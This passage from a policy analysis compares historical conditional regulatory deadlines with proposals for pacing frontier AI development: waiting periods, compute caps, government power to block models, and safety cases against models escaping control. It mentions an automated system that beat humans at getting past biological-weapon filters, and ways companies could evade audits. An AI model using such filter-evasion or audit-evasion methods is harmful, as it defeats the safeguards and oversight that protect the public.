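The remaining reductions took much longer. By 1977 the EPA and Congress had extended the deadline three times, and the full limits were due for the 1978 models. The companies weren't ready, and a filibuster had blocked a further extension in 1976, so they faced a shutdown of their production lines in late summer. The Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) describes an intensive lobbying campaign by the companies and the car workers' union. Congress passed a new schedule on 4 August, and President Carter signed it three days later.

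This was the kind of implicit pause that some people hope conditional AI rules will produce. The prospect of stopping was meant to pressure the carmakers, but as the date approached, it put more pressure on Congress than on them.

| Pollutant | Limit in the original schedule, grams per mile | Originally due | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 models | 1980 models |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 models | 1981 models, with waivers possible |
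| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 models | 1994 models, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) states that new cars first met the amended limits in 1981. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by the emission-control trade association MECA, dates the carbon monoxide limit to 1983. Waivers probably explain the difference, since the EPA could release companies from the stricter limit, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*. Congress kept the original nitrogen oxide limit only as a research objective.

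The technology had been closer than American carmakers suggested. In June 1976, California's air regulator announced that test Volvos had emitted less than all three original limits allowed, with nitrogen oxides at 0.17 grams per mile after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. The cars used a three-way catalyst, which removes all three pollutants, and an oxygen sensor, which helps keep the ratio of air to fuel within a narrow range. But the Volvo had a four-cylinder engine, and nobody had yet adapted the system to the larger engines in most American cars. By 1981, 69 percent of new cars fell into the National Research Council's category for three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both.

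### Automatic train control

In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew doesn't. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* counts 41 railways under the mandate.

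Engineers had already built such systems for particular lines, but not a national one in which any company's locomotive could run safely on any other company's track. The railways needed radio frequencies, thousands of antennas and accurate maps of their own lines. In 2013, federal telecommunications officials held up the antennas for about a year while they worked out how to review the sites.

The 2008 act had no suspension clause like the one for carmakers. In September 2015, several large railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals such as chlorine before the deadline, because running those trains after it would break the law. This would have hurt commuters and the water companies that needed the chlorine. They couldn't install the required equipment themselves, but they could complain to Congress, which extended the deadline in late October.

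The new deadline was the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the conditions for extra time included submitting a new schedule and certifying in writing that the railway would meet it. The largest freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger company, also had to have the system working, or in approved trials on trains in service, on most of the territory the law covered.

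Only four railways reported that they had finished by the end of 2018. But on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The extension probably worked better than the original deadline because regulators could check progress along the way. By then the railways had also paid for most of the equipment, so finishing cost them less than lobbying Congress again.

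Fatal accidents continued in the meantime. In May 2015, before the original deadline, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. In December 2017, during the extension, another Amtrak train took a curve too fast in Washington State, and three passengers died. Two months later, two crew members died in South Carolina when a misaligned switch sent their train into a parked freight train. The signals there were off because workers were installing train control.

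The National Transportation Safety Board has said that the technology could have prevented numerous fatal crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020). If Congress had let the trains stop, many passengers would have driven instead, which is more dangerous, so the five deaths in 2017 and 2018 don't prove that it should have. But Congress could have extended the deadline while requiring lower speeds at dangerous curves until the system worked.

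### A ban that took effect if the regulator was late

By the early 1980s, Congress had lost patience with the EPA over hazardous waste. Companies could bury it cheaply while the agency worked on its rules, so they gained from every delay. The 1984 amendments to the federal waste law reversed that incentive. On a series of fixed dates, burying hazardous waste would become illegal unless the waste met an EPA treatment standard or somebody proved that it would not migrate from the site. If the EPA had not set a standard by then, there was no standard for companies to meet, and the ban applied in full.

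Lawyers called this a hammer. It was due to take effect for solvents and dioxins in November 1986, for a list of wastes that California had already restricted in July 1987, and for the remaining listed wastes in three groups between August 1988 and May 1990. Until May 1990, the first two of those three groups faced only a "soft hammer". If the EPA missed its deadline, a company could still use a landfill with modern liners, provided it certified that it had no practical alternative.

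Factories had once benefited from delays at the EPA, but now they needed the agency to finish its rules. The EPA issued the main rules almost exactly on the statutory dates, although it left some wastes under the soft hammer until 1990.

Congress treated a missing standard differently from a shortage of treatment plants. If the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, the EPA could postpone the ban on it for up to two years. The agency did this for dioxin wastes, which few incinerators could take. A single company could get a one-year extension, renewable once, but only if it had a binding contract to build or otherwise obtain the capacity.

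An equivalent AI rule would ban the use of a model above a threshold if no regulator had defined the required security, but would give extra time to a developer that had already ordered the building and the chips. The EU did nearly the reverse when its AI standards were late. It postponed the duties and let companies carry on until those duties began.

The hammer also has weaknesses. The EPA generally based its standards on the best treatment already demonstrated, so the law spread existing technology more than it forced invention. A regulator facing a ban may also prefer a poor standard to none. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected parts of the final rule that had let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic substances in them. If no treatment had existed for a common waste, factories would have appealed to Congress, as the carmakers did.

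### California's open-ended wait for nuclear waste disposal

A 1976 California law bars the state from approving a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a technology for disposing of high-level waste has been demonstrated and that the federal government has approved it. The state legislature can then reject the finding. An approved and demonstrated method satisfies this requirement even if no disposal site is operating.

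The commission found in 1978 that no such technology existed, and reaffirmed this in 2005. The federal government had promised to start taking waste from power companies in 1998, but abandoned work on its only chosen site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, around 2010.

Two power companies challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, so California could not have defended the ban as a safety measure. The court accepted that the ban's purpose was economic. Without a place to send the waste, a plant might become unpredictably expensive or have to close.

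This default has lasted because it doesn't hurt anyone who can end it. A Californian power company can't approve a national waste site, and the federal officials who can approve one lose nothing if California builds no new reactors. Many Californians also oppose nuclear power and are content to wait. When a halt has no deadline, people who like it have a reason to oppose the safeguard that would end it, and some opponents of AI development might oppose safeguards for the same reason.

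The law's effect is hard to judge because American power companies stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s for other reasons, mainly cost. The law also allowed plants already under construction to proceed. One of them, Diablo Canyon, has operated since the 1980s and adds to the waste. In 2022 the legislature voted to let it run until 2030. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed exempting small modular reactors from the ban, although they also produce high-level waste.

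### Why companies may invest less if they expect a waiver

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) offers a general explanation for the carmakers' behaviour. In its four-stage model, a regulator announces a future standard, companies decide how much to spend on making compliance cheaper, the regulator sees the results and adjusts the standard, and the companies then compete in the market. If compliance is still expensive at the third stage, a regulator who cares about the public's overall welfare will relax the standard. Companies know this when they decide how much to spend, so they may spend less.

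A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Let *K* be the cost of developing and installing the safeguard, *L* the loss to a company that has no safeguard when the government enforces the deadline, *w* the probability of a waiver and *s* the probability that the development work succeeds. If a waiver costs the company nothing, it invests only when

*s* × (1 − *w*) × *L* > *K*.

Suppose *L* is 200 and *K* is 50. If the work is certain to succeed, the company invests as long as the chance of a waiver is below 75 percent. If the work has an even chance of success, the company invests only if the chance of a waiver is below 50 percent. So a deadline is least effective when nobody knows how to build the safeguard, which is also when a waiver is most likely.

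The argument holds only if legislators and regulators can't bind themselves or their successors, and would rather relax a deadline than enforce it on companies that can't comply. It also requires that companies expect the deadline to be relaxed, and that they either act together or have nothing to gain from being ready before their rivals.

The history of the car industry strongly supports the first two premises. In his 1977 *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet*, Muskie complained that the EPA had granted carmakers every waiver they requested, though he was arguing for his own bill. According to a commentary in *Technology Forcing* (1990), if a government regulates too strictly, companies "can count upon somebody stepping in" to relieve them. If so, a somewhat weaker requirement may produce more investment, because companies expect the government to enforce it.

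Some evidence also suggests that companies acted on the expectation. Gerard and Lave have suggested that doubts about whether regulators would enforce the law may have kept Chrysler from investing in research, according to a 2008 text quoted in *Regulator credibility*. Chrysler also dropped the catalyst maker Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials said this was punishment for publicly contradicting Chrysler about what was feasible, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. If Engelhard was right, companies can also weaken a deadline by discouraging the people who could prove that it is achievable.

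But the same text reports that General Motors and Ford invested heavily, even though they faced the same regulator and had the same reasons to expect a waiver. This counts against the simple argument. One explanation, from Puller's model, is that a company that can comply more cheaply than its rivals benefits from a strict standard, because the standard raises their costs more than its own. When several companies compete, this incentive can offset the temptation to hold back investment. In some cases, a regulator who can adjust the standard can even get more clean technology than one who must fix it in advance.

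General Motors seems to fit this pattern. Dexter reports one observer's estimate that the company spent about $215 million on catalytic converters. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 level, General Motors testified that the converters were ready. Volvo and Saab adopted the three-way catalyst partly to protect their American sales when rising costs in Sweden were making their cars expensive, and they had no reason to hide test results that would embarrass American carmakers.

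Taylor et al. (2005) found that regulation of power plant emissions, and even the anticipation of it, also stimulated invention in pollution controls. Regulation had more influence than public spending on research. This shows that a deadline can be useful without being perfectly credible. The inventors might still have done more if they had been certain of enforcement, so the finding doesn't refute the argument about waivers.

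The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, and it depends partly on competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls, and a settlement then barred them from sharing emissions research. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left a gap in information, which the EPA had to fill through its own hearings and technical assessments. The ban may have slowed the engineering, but it also made it harder for the companies to agree to delay. AI developers that cooperate on safeguards could finish sooner, or they could find it easier to join together in telling a regulator that the safeguards are impossible.

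### What made some deadlines easier to believe

In every case where companies eventually complied, a known engineering approach helped. Suppliers sold catalysts for mining machinery before carmakers needed them, railways had run train control on individual lines, and incinerators already existed. A regulator who can point to a working example can better answer the claim that nobody can comply. In 1977, Volvo's results gave Congress a good reason to keep the final limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, even as it postponed them.

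Regulators could monitor an industry more closely when it had few companies. The EPA could test a large share of the industry's prototypes, and the railway regulator could follow 41 companies one by one. But a few large companies can be too important to shut down. The most effective default of the four was the one for hazardous waste, which came from thousands of businesses. The few leading AI developers are easy to monitor, but governments and businesses increasingly depend on their models, so a threat to switch them all off would be about as believable as the threat to close Detroit's carmakers.

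A threat to charge for delay is more believable than a threat of closure, because a government can collect a fee while the plant keeps running. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments imposed this kind of charge on factories and power plants that missed their deadlines. The charge equalled what the owner saved by not complying, minus whatever the owner spent that quarter on complying. For example, a plant that avoided $400,000 a quarter in financing costs and $100,000 in running costs would owe $500,000. If it spent $300,000 that quarter on building the required equipment, it would owe $200,000.

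In the earlier example, suppose the chance of a waiver is 90 percent and the work is certain to succeed. The expected loss from being unprepared is 20, which is less than the 50 the work costs, so the company doesn't invest. If a waiver costs 50 instead of nothing, the expected loss rises to 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, and the company invests even though the government almost certainly won't shut it down.

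For an AI developer, the saving would include the profit from using or selling the model early as well as the postponed cost of security. The sum could be very large, and the developer would know far more about it than the regulator. The charge also wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous model in the meantime. It suits safeguards that a developer could finish by spending more, such as secure buildings, much better than proof of alignment.

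## Rules that apply while safeguards are still missing

Since a charge for delay can't produce proof of alignment, some proposals demand things that a developer can do before it has such proof.

| Rule | Trigger | Demand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public roadmap | A date the developer chooses | Reach the goal or explain | The developer moves the date or drops the goal |
| Waiting period | A more capable model finishes training | Keep it out of capability research for a fixed time | The developer relabels the research |
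| Cap on computing power | A date in law | Keep capability research below a fixed share | The developer hides or misclassifies work |
| Power to block | An official finds the risk unacceptable | Stop training, use or release | The official lacks evidence or gives in to pressure |
| Review deadline | The developer submits a model | Wait for the evaluator until the deadline | The evaluator is late and the developer goes ahead |

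### Anthropic's dated goals

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its policy calls for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic hopes that public deadlines will act as a "forcing function" and get departments with different managers to work together (Anthropic, 2026). For several goals, it also says how confident it is of meeting them. The results below come from the roadmap's update log and from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions.

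| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Study how research would work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then largely finished |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Beat outside testers at getting past the filters for weapons questions | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
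| Check alignment and training data systematically | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |

The testing goal produced the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with people who had competed for rewards. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks to months. The result is also a reason for concern about the filters, because an attacker with a similar system could presumably search for ways past them just as quickly.

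The security study shows how easily a goal can be delayed. Anthropic postponed the study in May to concentrate on ordinary security improvements, which may well have been the right choice. At the time, it also doubted that the isolated networks SL5 requires would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had done little work on the corresponding physical security.

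The alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It then retired the goal without setting a replacement.

Williams and Freund describe the roadmap as a list of non-binding goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it, but it doesn't need any outsider's agreement to change one. It also doesn't have to hold back a model if it misses a goal. Anthropic expected to have met most of the goals by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. When it declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, centralised records of all critical development work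 were not due until January 2027, and the main package of security improvements was not due until July.

### Amodei's five principles

In October, Anthropic added a goal to publish options for governing the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it had not. Amodei published an outline on 30 November, in the second of two essays on "pacing" the frontier. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean choosing how fast AI development proceeds, whereas a pause stops it. Leicht warns that nobody has settled how to pace development, and that if nobody does, policymakers will turn to a flawed method.

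Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access an employee has.
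- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
- The government would slow the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power for AI research or by blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to both methods in the last element but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

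Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He adds that complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this last point with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It plans to use the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic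 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic has paused general releases until its misuse filters improve. It also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, but safety and security work is exempt. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved.

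Anthropic can end the 14-day wait at any time. It is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require.

### How much time a wait buys

The effect of a waiting period depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose a company's research runs at speed *a* with its old model and would run at speed *b* with the new one. If it has to wait *W* days, the time it loses is

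*W* × (1 − *a*/*b*).

With a 90-day wait, the company loses 45 days of research if the new model would have doubled its research speed, but only about 8 days if the model would have added 10 percent. The rule therefore slows research most when AI contributes most to it, without anyone having to measure that contribution first. Anthropic's doubling test, by contrast, depends on an estimate that Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators have struggled to make.

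The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has used its own model to estimate the effect of several measures. The first three rows come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one training run by six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
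| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research | The wait continues while AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
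| Cap capability research at 15 percent of computing power | The cap starts in January 2027 | About a year before an "intelligence explosion" |

The figures for the three delays are medians, and Lifland stresses that the longer wait is highly uncertain. He also thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The last figure is a rough estimate of when AI might start improving itself explosively, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The group favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, which is a reason to check its assumptions, though it also calls the waiting period promising.

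The difference between the first two rows is still informative. Postponing a training run gives researchers time to improve their methods and use the improvements in that run. But a wait that applies to every new model takes away some of the AI labour that would have produced those improvements.

A company could partly evade the required wait by splitting one large improvement into many small ones, none of which makes its model "significantly" more capable than before. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule covers all of these small improvements. A company could also describe capability research as safety work, and some projects, such as getting models to follow instructions reliably, are both. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing almost any such rule requires an audit of computing power,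 because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on machines nobody monitors.

The rule buys time for testing and repairs, but the company still has to guard the model's weights.

### Capping the computing power for AI research

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log everything it runs on its AI chips and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. It would publish the totals, which an outside auditor would verify. In their example, an unrestricted company uses about 66 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities, and much of the rest serves customers. A cap would force it to shift most of that 66 percent to customers, safety research or misuse filters.

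A percentage cap gets weaker as the company grows. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts the computing power for capability research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total supply triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary growth, research will have as much computing power as before after about 16 months. That is still less than it would have had without the cap, but research is again growing quickly. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, among other options, a limit that wouldn't grow with the industry, set at 10 percent of the computing power companies were using at the end of 2026.

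Larsen and Dean admit that capability research is hard to define. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole but may discourage useful safety research. In the version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method couldn't withstand companies determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reports using the 15 percent allowed by the cap might really be using 21 percent, which is two-fifths more.

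A cap also doesn't make anyone spend the freed computing power on safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask whether computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers. In the model, diverting it from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent if the chance at full speed is 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

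This challenges the idea that slowing capability research is the main way to reduce risk. But the conclusion depends on how much safety a given amount of computing power can provide, which nobody knows, and on how heavily the regulator weighs the services customers lose. The remaining risk is also enormous in both cases, so neither method is enough even in this model.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), rates compute caps as roughly equal to or slightly better than waiting periods. A cap slows research immediately, and a waiting period has lasting benefits. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine the two, but if one proves much easier to pass into law, they would push for that one.

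### An official who can say no

A law can let the government block a dangerous model without specifying what would make it safe. In his June 2026 framework, Amodei applied this power to deployment, and in November he extended it to training and internal use. The change matters because a company might never release a model that does AI research.

Using such a power requires judging what risk is acceptable. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes that science can't yet settle, but still thinks a government should decide, because a company can't be trusted to weigh public risks against its own benefits. The argument about the company's incentives is persuasive, but moving the decision to a government doesn't give officials better evidence, and a government that depends on a developer's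 models may not want to stop that developer.

OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. Under the proposal, a federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would test the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but not forbid a release. The company would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm.

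Companies would not have to submit models until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would then have a fixed period for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

If five companies submit models in the same month and CAISI can evaluate only two in the time allowed, the other three can release theirs without a completed evaluation and have no findings to publish. Khan objects that the rule is therefore weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, but Khan thinks the supply of experts would be a tighter limit than money, because AI companies can pay them more.

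A deadline protects companies from an agency that blocks a product by never finishing its work, and it gives the agency a reason to hurry. But the American hazardous waste law pressured the regulator to hurry without letting companies go ahead. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, though Congress would still have to decide what happens when the extension ends. It could, for example, let the company serve a small group of vetted customers until the evaluation is complete.

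OpenAI wanted a federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither set of rules would protect anyone in the meantime.

### Westover's case against pacing by safety cases

Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up, but somebody still has to judge those safeguards. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project on the day Amodei's essay appeared, argues against one way of doing this, in which a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If the auditors weren't convinced, the company would halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

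His first premise is that a company can create danger without deploying a dangerous model. A company that is close to building such a model has discovered methods that a state could steal and use, even if the company never builds or deploys the model. Testing each deployment, even perfectly, would not detect this risk.

He also thinks companies following the rule would slow down too late. A driver who knows exactly where a cliff is can still go over it if the brakes are weaker than expected. Similarly, an AI company might misjudge how long it takes to stop, and governments might have too little time left to negotiate an international agreement. Having already slowed down is also more credible to other companies and countries than promising to stop later.

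The second main premise is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on debatable judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, so that companies continue as before but with official endorsement.

This step depends on the claim about pressure, because if nobody can make a sound case, a strict auditor would reject every case and the rule would become an indefinite pause. Westover recognises that the rule might stop companies for too long, which could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead, but he treats this as a smaller problem. The main disagreement is about what auditors would do when a company brings them an expensive model and an argument that nobody can properly check. The Nimrod adviser who endorsed unfinished work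 is a bad precedent, although that adviser lacked the kind of power that Westover's critics would give auditors.

Without clear criteria, auditors might also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover concludes that governments should slow all frontier companies now, for example by making them wait six months before using new models for AI research. Companies would use the time to secure themselves against states and work on alignment, while researchers developed better ways to assess risk.

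His argument is strongest against a rule that covers only deployment. Amodei's version also blocks training, so it could stop a company before the dangerous model exists, though it would do little about methods the company has already discovered. The second premise also fits alignment better than weight security, because an auditor can inspect much of a company's weight security.

### Why tie the delay to safeguards at all

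A rule tied to safeguards ends when the missing safeguards are in place, so nobody has to guess in advance how long they will take to build. Suppose a cap instead slows AI by a fixed 12 months. If the missing safeguard takes 4 months to build, the cap holds back useful products for 8 months after it is ready. If the safeguard takes 36 months, the delay ends two years too early.

The incentives differ too. Under a cap, a company with excellent security faces the same limit as a careless one, so the cap doesn't reward care. If the delay instead depends on safeguards, the first company to finish them can proceed first. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has also argued for blocking internal use based on risk assessments rather than shifting computing power.

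Supporters of fixed limits can answer that a company can benefit from merely seeming careful. Auditors can count chips more reliably than they can assess a model's goals, so a crude limit may work better in practice. Lobbyists could persuade legislators to set the limit too high, but everyone could see what it was.

A compromise is to make the cap conditional. The research group IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving users and developing applications. This avoids slowing AI before the danger appears and doesn't require a finished safeguard, but it brings back the problem of deciding when a company has crossed the threshold.

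Engineers can list what is missing from weight security, so it seems better there to make the delay last until the safeguard is in place. For alignment, a minimum wait or a cap gives some protection even if the evidence is poor, and regulators could add a safety case requirement once they know what a good case looks like.

### Rivals and the Chinese lead problem

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think any slowdown would help China. Parekh reports that several technology leaders supported Amodei's September call to slow down, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that a cap would restrict, but the concern about rivals doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives.

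Amodei shares some of that concern. He rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in the models they build. A six-week delay uses up a modest part of that lead, but a year's delay might use all of it.

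Westover thinks the American lead is more robust than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress and would slow down if American progress did. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of the lead, since the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments.

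A simple calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If American companies may use at most 15 percent for capability research, they have 1.35 units between them. Chinese companies that use 66 percent have 0.66, so the Americans still have about twice as much. But if four American companies share their total equally, each has 0.34, and China could pull ahead of any one of them by pooling its resources. Parrack discusses this objection and the risk that export controls fail.

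Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He believes reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead would allow it to slow down alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Westover's fallback includes sabotaging Chinese AI development, which could provoke retaliation and make a later agreement harder.

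Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. But he doubts that Anthropic's standard of good practice is anywhere near high enough. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents domestic regulation as comparatively promising and international restraint as the harder problem.

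In an international slowdown, each country would need a way to check the other's conduct. The audits that Larsen and Dean propose could be practice, since they would show whether outsiders can reliably tell how a company uses its chips. American companies could start the audits before Congress or China agreed to anything.
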